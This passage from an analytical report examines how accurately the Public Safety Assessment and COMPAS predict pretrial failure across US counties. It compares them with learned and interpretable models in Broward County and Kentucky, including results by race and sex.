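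Most of the FTA and NCA figures are between 0.62 and 0.71, close to the 0.70 that Northpointe reported for COMPAS's general score in Broward County. This similarity does not show that the tools are equally good, because the defendants, outcomes and follow-up periods all differ. The Broward study followed people for two years, while follow-up in the New Mexico districts averaged under four months.

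For Kentucky, Matthew DeMichele and colleagues used more than 168,000 cases, far more than any study in the table. APPR reports that their AUCs were above 0.64 for all three outcomes, while Severson and colleagues give a range of 0.67 to 0.70. Other researchers have compared the PSA with learned models in the same state. Harris County, Texas, is at the other extreme, with an AUC of only 0.55 for FTA in more than 60,000 cases.

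Zottola and colleagues' table of earlier validations lists Volusia County, Florida, as fair for FTA and good for NCA. Those ratings call for some caution because the same table lists Harris County as good for FTA and fair for NCA, the reverse of APPR's summary.

Verbal ratings are a poor substitute for the AUC because researchers attach different words to the same number. An AUC of 0.65 is "good" on Zottola and colleagues' scale, "fair" on Severson and colleagues' and "moderate" on Lovins and Magnuson's. The first two groups both base their labels on work by Desmarais and Singh.

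### Two reports from 2025 and 2026

New Mexico's FTA result is the best in the table. In the two districts, 90 percent of defendants with an FTA score of 1 came to court, compared with 48.5 percent of those with a score of 6, and the rate fell with each increase in score. The combined AUC of 0.713 slightly overstates the tool's accuracy, because it partly reflects the difference between the districts' rates of missed court appearances (35 and 21 percent). The AUCs within the individual districts were 0.704 and 0.700.

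The New Mexico sample has problems as well. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases and dropped about four-fifths of them, largely because jail release records elsewhere in the state were incomplete or unreadable. Their method excludes defendants who stayed in custody, but their table lists only 9,067 of the remaining 10,871 as released. If the other 1,804 were in jail, they would count as successes without having had a chance to fail.

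Multnomah County's results were weaker, particularly for people facing felony charges. The AUC for NCA was 0.59 in felony cases and 0.63 in misdemeanour cases, and the FTA figures were almost identical. Lovins and Magnuson suggest that felony cases last longer and so give everyone more time to fail, whatever their score. That explanation is less convincing as a general rule because New Mexico's cases were all felonies and its AUCs were higher.

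### One score, several levels of risk

The PSA uses the same formula everywhere, but the risk associated with a given score varies from place to place. The table shows the percentage of people at the lowest and highest scores who had the outcome.

| | FTA score 1 | FTA score 6 | NCA score 1 | NCA score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean County | 9 | 52 | 4 | 30 |
| New Mexico districts | 10 | 52 | 8 | 40 |
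| Multnomah County | 15 | 43 | 8 | 32 |
| Pennington County | 33 | 41 | 14 | 50 |

A defendant in Pennington County with an NCA score of 6 was much more likely to have a new arrest than one in McLean County with the same score. The difference may come from policing, how long cases last, which defendants judges release or how each county counts arrests. Multnomah County, for example, counted only new jail bookings, whereas the PSA's official definition, in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, includes arrests by citation or summons.

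National outcome rates could therefore mislead a judge even where the scores rank local defendants well. APPR's matrix template comes with national rates, which APPR says courts can replace with local ones after a validation.

The tool will also look less accurate than it is if judges monitor high scorers more closely and the monitoring works, because fewer of them will fail. Greiner and colleagues add that jailing the riskiest people has a similar effect. In Fulton County, though, judges did not follow the scores closely. Nearly 40 percent of the people who stayed in jail had a failure-to-appear score of 1 or 2, and about 10 percent of those released had a 5 or 6.

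### What the violence flag discards

The flag had a lower AUC than the NCA score in every study in the table that tested it, and a lower AUC than the FTA score in all of them except Harris County. Violent arrests are rare and hard to predict, but the flag's yes-or-no format also lowers its AUC, because it treats a defendant with 3 NVCA points the same as one with none.

Some invented figures show how much that can matter. Of these 1,000 defendants, 52 have a new violent arrest.

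| NVCA points | Defendants | New violent arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 400 | 8 |
| 2 | 300 | 15 |
| 3 | 200 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 100 | 13 |

Ranking people by these four levels gives an AUC of 0.68, while using the flag alone gives 0.58, although the formula and the defendants are the same. The flag also misses 39 of the 52 people with a violent arrest, because most of them have 3 points or fewer.

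The real results show a similar gap. The graded NVCA scale had AUCs of 0.65 in Fulton County, 0.64 in Thurston County and 0.66 in Pierce County, Washington, while the flags in the table range from 0.52 to 0.61. The scale and flag results come from different places, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much using the flag instead of the scale lowers the AUC.

In Multnomah County, 485 people were flagged, and 10.1 percent of them had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8 percent of everyone else. The flag therefore identified about 49 of the roughly 430 people who had a new violent arrest. The county had already decided to leave the flag out of its reports to judges, and Lovins and Magnuson endorsed that decision. APPR's rules require courts to report all three results, including the flag.

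The flag looks more useful in McLean and Harris counties, where flagged defendants were about three times as likely as the rest to have a new violent arrest. The rates were about 13 percent and 4 percent in McLean County, and 10.2 percent and 3.6 percent in Harris County. Still, nearly nine in ten flagged defendants in each county had no new violent arrest.

Severson and colleagues describe the flag's link with its outcome as the strongest of the three because the flag reduced the odds of avoiding a violent arrest by 64 percent, after they adjusted for supervision, time at risk and other differences. One FTA point reduced the odds of appearing in court by 25 percent. But the FTA scale has five steps and the flag has one, so going from an FTA score of 1 to 6 would, on their estimate, reduce the odds of appearing by 76 percent.

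Another reason violence results are hard to compare between counties is that each jurisdiction draws up its own list of violent offences, which affects both the points assigned and the outcome measured. Multnomah County's list includes first-degree burglary and hazing.

### Results by race and sex

APPR says the PSA predicts well "across all racial and ethnic groups". The local studies are less uniform than that. In McLean County the AUCs for FTA and NCA were significantly higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Multnomah County had a smaller gap in the same direction:

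| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| NCA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, examined 22,387 felony cases and found that the FTA and NCA scores were similarly accurate across racial groups, but that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. The newer New Mexico study could not compare accuracy by race because 65 percent of its records lacked the defendant's race.

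Even if a tool has the same AUC for two groups, the same score can correspond to a different risk in each. In Kentucky, Black defendants had lower failure-to-appear scores than white defendants who missed hearings at the same rate, so the tool underestimated Black defendants' risk. In Lucas County, Ohio, Black defendants missed hearings more often than white defendants at low scores and less often at the highest scores. Both studies found that the scores for new arrests predicted equally well for the two groups.

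Differences between men and women have no consistent direction either. The FTA score ranked defendants by risk slightly better among women than among men in New Mexico (0.73 and 0.70) and slightly worse in Multnomah County (0.62 and 0.64).

#### Pennington County

The most serious failure was in Pennington County, where Native American people made up 63 percent of the cases. Among white defendants, the share who came to court fell from 84 percent at an FTA score of 1 to 53 percent at a score of 6, as it should if the score predicts failure to appear. Among Native American defendants, the share rose from 43 to 60 percent. Zottola and colleagues advised the county not to use the FTA score to set release conditions, and to consider adding an assessment of factors that can change.

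Some of that reversal may come from how the county kept its records. Its system let staff enter a missed hearing or a new arrest for each case, but not both. A defendant who was arrested and then missed a hearing would therefore count as having come to court. New arrests are more common among people with long criminal records, who also tend to have high FTA scores, so the system could have left out many of their missed hearings.

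The recording rule does not easily explain why 57 percent of Native American defendants with the lowest FTA score missed a hearing, compared with 16 percent of white defendants. About 200 Native American cases had that score, too many to dismiss as a few odd cases. The report's totals are also puzzling. Missed hearings and new arrests each occurred in 37 percent of cases. If no case could have both, only about a quarter of defendants avoided both, but the summary gives that share as about two-thirds.

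### Where courts use it now

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, according to APPR. Zottola and colleagues counted hundreds of localities using it in at least 26 states in January 2025 and called it the most widely used pretrial tool. New Mexico had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Use can be modest in smaller places such as Missoula, Montana, where staff completed 1,185 assessments in 2025, according to the quarterly counts in the Office of Court Administrator's *Missoula* (2026).

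Several places released more people after adopting the PSA without a clear rise in missed hearings or arrests. In Yakima County, Washington, the release rate rose from 53 to 73 percent. But these places usually changed other things at the same time, such as their use of money bail. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change in release conditions came at the first hearing, before staff had completed the PSA. The researchers suggested that a change in local culture had contributed. Neither before-and-after comparisons nor validation studies can separate the PSA's effect from the effects of these other changes. That requires a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, Wisconsin.

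The formula has not changed. The points that Lovins and Magnuson list in January 2026 are identical to those in the foundation's 2016 statement, and APPR forbids courts to alter the factors, points or conversion. However, "new criminal activity" is now called "new criminal arrest", which more accurately describes what the tool predicts. APPR also now refers to a charge pending at the time of the arrest, whereas the 2016 statement referred to the time of the offence. This could matter to someone arrested long after the alleged crime.

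One proposed change, which would affect many more people, is to limit how far back the NCA score counts convictions and jail or prison sentences. It currently counts them from a person's whole adult life. DeMichele and three colleagues rescored jail admissions in a large jurisdiction in 2023, counting only convictions and sentences from the previous one to ten years. APPR reports that this reduced the proportion of Black people scored as high risk without making the score less accurate.

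## Both tools against learned models in Broward County

The validation studies of COMPAS and the PSA followed different defendants, but Wang and colleagues scored the same people in Broward County with both tools and trained nine models on those people's records. In their 2022 journal article, they conclude that several interpretable models match black-box ones and are "more accurate than COMPAS or the Arnold PSA". The Broward results support the claim of greater accuracy than COMPAS for only some of the models, and only in predicting any new charge within two years.

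Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, also paid for part of the study. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, helped invent RiskSLIM, one of the nine models. Neither the PSA nor RiskSLIM did especially well, so there is little sign that these interests affected the results.

### The people and the outcomes

The researchers started with the county's 11,757 pretrial assessments and kept the 1,954 for which they could also calculate a PSA score. They had considered 14 tools, but the PSA was the only one they could calculate from age and criminal history alone. The COMPAS scores came with the county's data.

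Follow-up began on the date of the current charge, or on the release date for people who went to prison for it. The researchers kept only people with a full follow-up period, which should avoid ProPublica's two-year sampling error. They counted any new charge in Broward County because requiring a conviction, as they did for their Kentucky data, would have cut the Broward sample to 1,297. The table gives the percentage of people with each kind of new charge.

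| New charge | Within 6 months | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| Violent | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Misdemeanour | 12.5 | 27.2 |
| Felony | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| Drug | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Property | 5.0 | 9.0 |

COMPAS and the PSA have scores only for the first two rows. The violent base rate is almost twice the 11 percent in ProPublica's main violent sample. The researchers identified violent charges from Florida statute numbers, which probably cover more offences than the FBI definition that ProPublica used.

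The models could use about 40 facts, including age, age at first charge, earlier arrests, missed hearings and counts of earlier charges by type. None came from an interview. Earlier charges counted even without a conviction, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could hold people accountable for crimes they did not commit.

### Choosing settings without seeing the test data

Most learning methods have settings that someone must choose, such as the number of trees in a random forest. A researcher who tries many settings and reports only the best test result will overstate the model's accuracy, because some settings do well by luck. Nested cross-validation prevents this by putting one round of cross-validation inside another.

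Wang and colleagues divided the 1,954 people into five parts of about 391 and set one part aside. They then divided the remaining 1,563 people into five smaller parts and used those to compare settings. They trained a model with the best setting on all 1,563 people and tested it on the 391 they had set aside. They repeated this process with each of the other four parts set aside and averaged the five AUCs. COMPAS and the PSA needed no training, so the researchers only had to calculate their AUCs.

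### From weighted sums to forests

Three of the nine models are weighted sums of the 40 or so facts. Many of those facts overlap, since someone with a lot of arrests usually has a lot of charges too, and an ordinary logistic regression can give some of them large weights by chance. Penalised logistic regression discourages this by adding a cost for large weights. The computer minimises one of these two sums, where *b* stands for the weights and λ for the strength of the penalty:

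- ridge (ℓ2): training error + λ × (*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …)
- lasso (ℓ1): training error + λ × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

The ridge penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero. The lasso penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding facts from the model.

A linear support vector machine also adds up weighted facts, but its weights define the boundary that leaves the widest gap between reoffenders and everyone else, with a penalty for each person who falls inside the gap or on the wrong side. It outputs a distance from the boundary instead of a probability, but that is enough to calculate an AUC.

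A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and everyone with the same answers gets the same score. For each question, the program picks the fact and threshold that best separate reoffenders from the rest. The study's single tree, built with a method called CART, could be up to five questions deep.

The two black-box models combine many such trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the training data and averages the trees' predictions. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, builds them in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In Broward County both methods used between 50 and 600 trees, none more than three questions deep.

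### Curves and steps

An explainable boosting machine is also made from small trees, but it keeps the effect of each fact separate:

log-odds of a new charge = *b*₀ + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(prior arrests) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

The odds are the chance of a new charge divided by the chance of none, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Each *f* can have any shape, and an official can view it as a graph but may have to read dozens of graphs to follow a whole prediction.

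Additive stumps replace the curves with steps. A stump is a single yes-or-no condition, such as being 30 or younger. Suppose that condition has a weight of 0.2 and being 21 or younger has a weight of 0.3. A person of 20 then gets 0.5 for age, a person of 25 gets 0.2 and a person of 40 gets 0. If all the age weights are positive, getting older can never raise the predicted risk, whereas it can in the CORELS rule list. The researchers set the weights with a lasso regression that used at most 15 of the original facts.

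The thresholds for the stumps were chosen by looking for sharp drops in the explainable boosting machine's curves. If those curves came from all 1,954 people, the test data slightly influenced the thresholds, and the results for additive stumps and RiskSLIM are slightly too good.

### RiskSLIM's points tables

RiskSLIM (Risk-Calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Models) produces a points table like the PSA's, but an algorithm chooses the factors and the points together. Let *y* be 1 for a person who reoffended and −1 for one who did not, and let each *x* be 1 if a stump applies to that person and 0 if it does not. The person's total is *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and the program minimises

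average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) + *C* × number of factors with points

Every *b* must be a whole number, and in this study the points had to be between −5 and 5. The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened. If *s* is 1, the predicted risk is 73 percent, which adds 0.31 to the error if the person reoffends and 1.31 if not. The second term adds a penalty for each row of the table.

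Wang and colleagues set *C* to 0.000001, which is too small to remove many rows. The whole-number rule probably does more to keep the tables short. One point always adds 1 to *s*, which multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 2.7. A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.3 would need about a quarter of a point, so the best table will usually leave it out.

Whole numbers also make the search hard. With 15 stumps and 11 possible values for each, there are about 4 quadrillion tables. The researchers first used a lasso regression to shorten the list of stumps, usually to between 12 and 20. They accepted a table if the software could show within 1,000 seconds that its objective was less than 5 percent away from the best possible value. The tables are therefore close to optimal for the shortlisted stumps but not necessarily for all the facts in the data.

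This is the table for any new charge within two years:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the past three years | 1 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 2)), which gives four possible results:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a new charge | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

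A 31-year-old man who was charged with theft last year has 2 points and a 50 percent risk. At 32, with the same record, his risk would be 27 percent. A 40-year-old man with several old felony charges but no charges in the past three years could have no points, because the table doesn't count felonies, violence or time in prison.

The table for violent charges has five factors, each worth one point: being 30 or younger, four or more earlier violent charges, seven or more earlier arrests, a violent current charge, and any charge in the past three years. The risk rises from 2 percent with no points to 73 percent with five. A violent current charge also earns a point in the six-month version. The COMPAS violent score does not use the current charge, but it improved the algorithm's predictions in this sample, and the PSA's developers had also found it useful.

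### The results

The table gives the average AUC for each tool and model.

| | Any, 2 years | Any, 6 months | Violent, 2 years | Violent, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.577 | 0.649 | 0.675 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | 0.609 | not given | not given |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.655 | 0.671 |
| Single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.631 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.620 | 0.665 | 0.676 |
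| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.680 |
| Lasso regression | 0.650 | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.651 |
| Ridge regression | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Support vector machine | 0.670 | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.619 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| XGBoost | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.676 | 0.685 |

All nine learned models predicted any new charge within two years with a higher AUC than the PSA, and all but RiskSLIM and the single tree had a higher AUC than COMPAS.

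COMPAS also did better than the PSA over both periods. The comparison is useful because both sets of scores are for the same people, although the PSA scores in this study may be slightly inaccurate.

#### Could the gaps be chance?

Each AUC in the first column has a standard deviation between 0.019 and 0.027 across the five test sets. Ridge regression's lead over COMPAS, 0.039, is nearly two of these standard deviations, and the explainable boosting machine's lead of 0.033 is about one and a half. This comparison slightly understates how reliable the leads are, because the standard deviation describes a result from 391 people, and an average over all 1,954 is more precise.

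A common approximation puts the sampling error of an AUC at about 0.013 for a sample of this size and base rate. The error in the gap between two AUCs would then be about 0.018 if they were independent. It is probably smaller here, because all the scores depend on age and criminal record and so tend to misjudge the same people. Ridge regression's lead over COMPAS is therefore probably real in this sample, and its lead of 0.065 over the PSA almost certainly is. The gap of 0.007 between COMPAS and RiskSLIM is far too small to matter. (Picking out the best of nine models after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead slightly.)

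Over six months the best model's lead over COMPAS shrinks to 0.016, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Some of these figures are unstable. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained the models on Broward data using only the information they also had for Kentucky. Ridge regression's results hardly changed. But the single tree's AUC for any charge within two years rose from 0.613 to 0.629, and RiskSLIM's for violent charges rose from 0.655 to 0.670, even though both models had less information. RiskSLIM's AUC for drug charges within six months rose from 0.650 to 0.719. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between models in the main results.

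#### The missing violent score

Wang and colleagues say in their methods section that they will test the COMPAS violent score on violent charges within two years, but the results table in both the 2020 version and the journal article has only a dash where that result should be. The study therefore provides no evidence that any learned model predicts violence better than COMPAS. ProPublica's concordance of 0.651 for the violent score cannot replace the missing result, because it is based on different people and a narrower definition of violence.

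The PSA and the learned models can be compared from these results, and their AUCs are close. About 410 people had a new violent charge within two years, so the sampling error is larger, about 0.016 for a single AUC. XGBoost's lead of 0.027 over the PSA could be chance, and RiskSLIM's lead is only 0.006. Over six months, the PSA had a higher AUC than five of the nine learned models.

The PSA's figures for violence are closer to other counties' results for the graded NVCA scale than to their results for the yes-or-no flag, so the study probably used the total points. A court that saw only the flag would have a less accurate tool than the one in this study.

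The journal article describes the models more cautiously in its list of contributions than in its abstract. According to the same list in the 2020 version, the models perform better than existing tools. The journal article's list says they perform approximately as well and sometimes better, which fits the Broward results.

### Why COMPAS did worse than in the larger sample

Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.70 for the general score in ProPublica's larger Broward sample. The difference of about 0.07 is more than five times the sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

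Other methods besides COMPAS also did worse. Even Dressel and Farid's online workers had an AUC of about 0.71 on defendants from the larger sample, while none of the nine models here exceeded 0.67 when predicting any new charge. Something about these people or this outcome made reoffending harder to predict by any method.

One possible cause is how the researchers selected the 1,954 people. If they could calculate a PSA score only for people with enough of a court record, they would have excluded many people with no record, who are among the easiest to identify as low risk. The base rate of 45.5 percent fits this explanation, since it is higher than the 36 percent in Barenstein's corrected file.

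Different definitions of the outcome could also explain both differences. ProPublica counted only offences that led to a jail booking, while Wang and colleagues counted any charge. Minor charges raise the base rate, and they may depend more on luck and on where the police patrol. Scoring the excluded people on the same outcome would show which explanation matters more.

The COMPAS figures of 0.631 and 0.70 describe different groups and outcomes, so 0.631 is not a better estimate of the tool's accuracy than 0.70. Only 0.631 is comparable with the other AUCs in the table.

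### How fair the contest was

Wang and colleagues tested the COMPAS scores as the county used them, before trial, although Northpointe designed them for people under correctional supervision. That is a sensible test of the county's decision, but COMPAS might do better against learned models among people on probation or parole.

The mismatch for the PSA was different. It predicts new arrests until the case ends, but the study used fixed periods so that the results would not depend on how quickly a court resolves cases. Six months is closer to a pretrial period than two years, yet the PSA's AUC for any new charge was even lower over six months. The long follow-up is therefore unlikely to explain its poor result.

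The tool's treatment of age is a more likely reason. In this sample, the rate of new charges was highest between the ages of about 18 and 29 and fell after that. The PSA gives a 25-year-old defendant no more points for age than a 55-year-old, while RiskSLIM's age threshold was 31.

The researchers may also have been unable to reproduce the PSA exactly. It counts convictions, but their list of Broward facts mostly counts charges. The list also omits whether another case was pending at the time of the current offence, the factor with the most NCA points. The nearest entry is the number of times a person had picked up a new charge during an earlier case. Unless the researchers used information that is not on the list, they tested an approximation of the PSA, and the real one might have done better.

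Like the short rules, the learned models had the advantage of local training data. When the researchers trained the models on Kentucky data instead, none kept its lead over COMPAS. The results show that a county might predict better with a model trained on its own data, but not that Northpointe or the PSA's developers chose a poor method.

For the same reason, the study is weak evidence against interviews. The researchers note that their models outperformed COMPAS without using any changeable facts except current age, and infer that such facts may not improve prediction. To test this, they would need to train two models on the same people, one with the interview answers and one without.

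The comparison also covers only how well the tools and models rank people by risk. For the regressions and additive stumps, the researchers gave reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal total weight in training. This has little effect on the AUC, but it pushes the average predicted risk towards 50 percent. The base rate for violent charges is 21 percent, so the county would have to correct the probabilities before showing them to a judge. There are also no results by race or sex for Broward County, because the groups were too small for reliable figures.

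### Interpretable models and black boxes

The other main claim in the article, that the best interpretable models predict about as well as the best black-box ones, has good support in Broward County. The explainable boosting machine beat or came within 0.01 of the best baseline model (the baselines were the regressions, support vector machine, random forest and XGBoost) on ten of the twelve outcomes, all except the two for drug charges. Additive stumps came about that close on only five outcomes and trailed by 0.017 to 0.042 on the others. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) had argued that courts and hospitals should use models people can understand instead of black boxes with explanations added later. A court's use of a black box is hard to defend if it predicts no better than an interpretable model.

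The word "interpretable" covers very different models here, though. Rudin, in *Scoring Systems*, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints specific to its field so that people can understand it better. An explainable boosting machine can meet that definition with dozens of curves, but a defence lawyer could not check its score by hand. RiskSLIM's tables are the only learned models in the study as easy to check as the PSA, and they had a lower AUC than the best baseline on all twelve outcomes. The gap was 0.046 for any new charge within two years. The article's table contradicts the claim in its discussion that RiskSLIM did as well as the best black-box models in Broward County.

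Ridge regression was the best model for any new charge, ahead of the random forest and XGBoost, and did about as well as XGBoost for violent charges. Wang and colleagues class it as non-interpretable because it may use too many facts for a person to follow, but it is still a weighted sum that a county could publish in full. A gain from complexity would be hard to detect in this sample anyway, because flexible models need a lot of data to find patterns that a weighted sum misses. Wheeler, in *New paper*, an account of a winning entry in a recidivism forecasting competition, says that regression comes close to tree-based models even with about 20,000 records, ten times as many as in Broward County.

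### Points tables for a single cut-off

An earlier study was more favourable to short points tables. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) used records of 33,796 people released in 1994 from prisons in 15 states. Its models predicted arrests within three years for six outcomes: any crime, drug crime and four kinds of violence. They used 48 yes-or-no facts, such as being 18 to 24 at release or having an earlier arrest for a drug offence. The records had almost nothing on education or employment, and the researchers left out drug treatment because fewer than 14 percent of the entries were usable.

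Zeng and colleagues tested nine methods, including SLIM, the predecessor of RiskSLIM. Like RiskSLIM, it produces tables of whole-number points, but it gives a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability. An agency can therefore use SLIM to find the table that correctly flags the most reoffenders while wrongly flagging no more than, say, 30 percent of people who will not reoffend. SLIM's tables were often as accurate as the most powerful black-box models. Decision trees did worse, as the single tree did in Broward County.

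SLIM may have compared better than RiskSLIM partly because the two studies measured accuracy differently. Zeng and colleagues made a new SLIM table for each balance between missed reoffenders and false alarms. In Broward County, a single RiskSLIM table had to rank everyone, and its four possible totals left many people tied. An agency that needs only one cut-off could lose less accuracy with a short table than RiskSLIM's AUC suggests.

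The 1994 study tested neither COMPAS nor the PSA, so it cannot show how such tables compare with them. It also covered people leaving prison, whose records and ages differ from those of defendants awaiting trial.

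## The Public Safety Assessment against learned models in Kentucky

The Broward County sample was too small to reveal modest differences between models or to compare results by race and sex. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the records of 250,778 people in Kentucky, which has used the PSA since 2013. They could not include COMPAS because the state's data contained no COMPAS scores.

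Eight of the nine learned models ranked people better than the PSA for both general and violent recidivism, over six months and over two years. RiskSLIM, the ninth, roughly matched the PSA over two years. But when the researchers trained the models on Broward County's records instead, none of the nine ranked people in Kentucky better than the PSA did.

### People, scores and outcomes

The data came from two state systems, one for pretrial interviews and one for court cases. The researchers included only people assessed from July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA. Pretrial officers had recorded the scores at the time, so the researchers did not have to reconstruct them as they did for Broward County. Kentucky's specialists still complete the PSA, according to a presentation by the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026).

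The study used the PSA's raw point totals for new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity, and did not test its score for failure to appear. Wang and colleagues say that judges in Kentucky see these totals labelled as low, medium or high risk. Using the raw totals slightly favours the PSA, because converting them to six levels or a yes-or-no flag discards information.

Recidivism here meant a new charge that led to a conviction. Within two years, 20.4 percent of people had such a charge and 3.4 percent had a violent one. Within six months, the rates were 5.7 and 0.7 percent. The Broward rates were much higher, but they included charges that never led to a conviction, so the difference does not mean that people in Kentucky reoffend less. Even the rarest of these outcomes happened to about 1,750 people, more than four times the number with a new violent charge within two years in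 the Broward sample.

The learned models could use about 40 facts, mostly counts of earlier charges that had ended in conviction. These facts included the officers' entries for the PSA's factors, so the models had nearly all the information the PSA had and much more.

### The results

The table gives the average AUC across five test sets.

| | Any, 2 years | Any, 6 months | Violent, 2 years | Violent, 6 months |
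|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.810 |
| Single decision tree | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.822 |
| Additive stumps | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.836 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.751 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.843 |
| Lasso regression | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.769 | 0.834 |
| Ridge regression | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Support vector machine | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.833 |
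| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.847 |

In the first column, the standard deviation across test sets is only 0.003 or 0.004. Chance could explain the gap between the PSA and RiskSLIM in that column, but not the other models' leads over the PSA.

The explainable boosting machine scores 0.040 higher than the PSA in that column. Out of 1,000 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, the PSA ranks about 711 in the right order and the boosting machine about 751.

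An agency may care more about how many of the people it flags would reoffend. This number can be estimated from the AUC by assuming that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. At Kentucky's base rate, 204 out of 1,000 people would reoffend. If an agency flagged 200 of the 1,000 at random, it would find about 41 of the reoffenders. If it flagged the 200 with the highest scores, it would find about 82 with the PSA and about 91 with the boosting machine, a difference of about nine. Even with the boosting machine, more than half of the people flagged would not reoffend.

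#### A table with one fact

RiskSLIM's table for predicting any new charge within two years uses only the number of a person's earlier arrests that led to a conviction.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Three or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 |

The risk is 12 percent with no points, then 27, 50 and 73 percent in the next three bands, as in the Broward table. This four-band count came within 0.003 of the PSA, which uses seven factors to predict new criminal activity. One likely reason is that the PSA gives a single point for a misdemeanour conviction, whether the person has one or ten. The count also suits the outcome unusually well, since it records how often the person has already done what the models predict.

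The additive stumps model also gives more weight to criminal history than to age. Having five or more earlier arrests, compared with none or one, adds 1.38 to the log-odds of a new charge, while being 20 instead of 48 adds 0.31. The PSA gives as many points for being 22 or younger as for an earlier sentence to incarceration, but in the stumps model, being 22 instead of 30 counts for about a sixth as much as such a sentence.

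#### Readable and less readable models

XGBoost did best on all twelve outcomes in the Kentucky study. Its lead over the explainable boosting machine was between 0.004 and 0.012 in the four columns above. Wang and colleagues describe differences of about 0.01 as smaller than the uncertainty, but the gap of 0.008 for any charge within two years is about twice the standard deviation. With 128 times as many people as in Broward County, XGBoost's complexity probably did improve its predictions, though only slightly. The explainable boosting machine was also so slow to train that the researchers tried only one group of settings for it.

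The single decision tree, one of the weakest models in Broward County, did almost as well as the others in Kentucky. But it could be up to ten questions deep, which allows 1,024 final groups, and few people would call a tree of that size readable. RiskSLIM's tables, the only learned models as easy to check as the PSA, beat the PSA by 0.019 and 0.016 over six months but not by a meaningful amount over two years. So Kentucky could have predicted better than it did with the PSA, but mostly by using a longer model.

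### Conditions that helped the learned models

The researchers trained each model to predict the exact outcome it was later tested on. The PSA's developers chose its points to predict new arrests before a case closes, which takes 109 days on average in Kentucky. The PSA might have done better if the study had counted arrests over that shorter period, although its six-month results give no sign that the length of follow-up worsened its performance.

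Records from other states cause a subtler problem. Officers count convictions from elsewhere when they score the PSA, and Kentucky Pretrial Services says that staff check everyone against the National Crime Information Center, a federal database. The researchers' own counts of earlier charges cover only Kentucky, and so do the outcomes. Suppose a man with a long record in Tennessee is charged once in Kentucky, goes home and is convicted there again. The PSA would have scored him as high risk, correctly, but the study would count him as a non-reoffender. A model trained on these data can learn that Kentucky records are the best guide to Kentucky convictions. (It also lacks part of some people's histories, so the advantage is not all on one side.)

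Uncertainty about time served in prison had little effect on the predictive results. For people who went to prison for the current charge, the researchers started the follow-up at release and added the length of the sentence to the person's age. Kentucky's pretrial staff warned them that the sentence data might be unreliable, because some prisoners leave long before the stated end. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis as if nobody had served any time. The true time served lies between these two assumptions, which gave almost exactly the same predictive results.

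#### Choosing each person's current charge

How the researchers chose the current charge may matter more. According to the appendix, they set a cut-off date two years before the last charge in the data. They treated each person's latest charge before the cut-off as the current one and looked for new convictions after it.

If the cut-off fell in the middle of 2016, a woman charged in 2014 and again in 2015 would enter the study with her 2015 charge. Anyone who entered with a 2014 charge therefore could not have been charged again in 2015. If the appendix describes the method fully, people whose current charge came well before the cut-off could almost never count as having reoffended quickly.

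People who are often in court are more likely to have been charged shortly before any given date, and so more likely to count as reoffenders. This makes a long record look more predictive than it would be in a court that scores everyone on the day they arrive. The learned models could pick up this pattern during training, but the PSA's points were already fixed.

The base rates fit this account. The six-month rate for any new charge is 28 percent of the two-year rate in Kentucky but 48 percent in Broward County. The selection could also help explain why the Kentucky models did better over six months than over two years. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that treatment programmes have more time to change people's behaviour over two years. Measuring how much of the learned models' lead comes from the selection would require choosing the current charges differently and repeating the comparison.

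### Models trained in the other place

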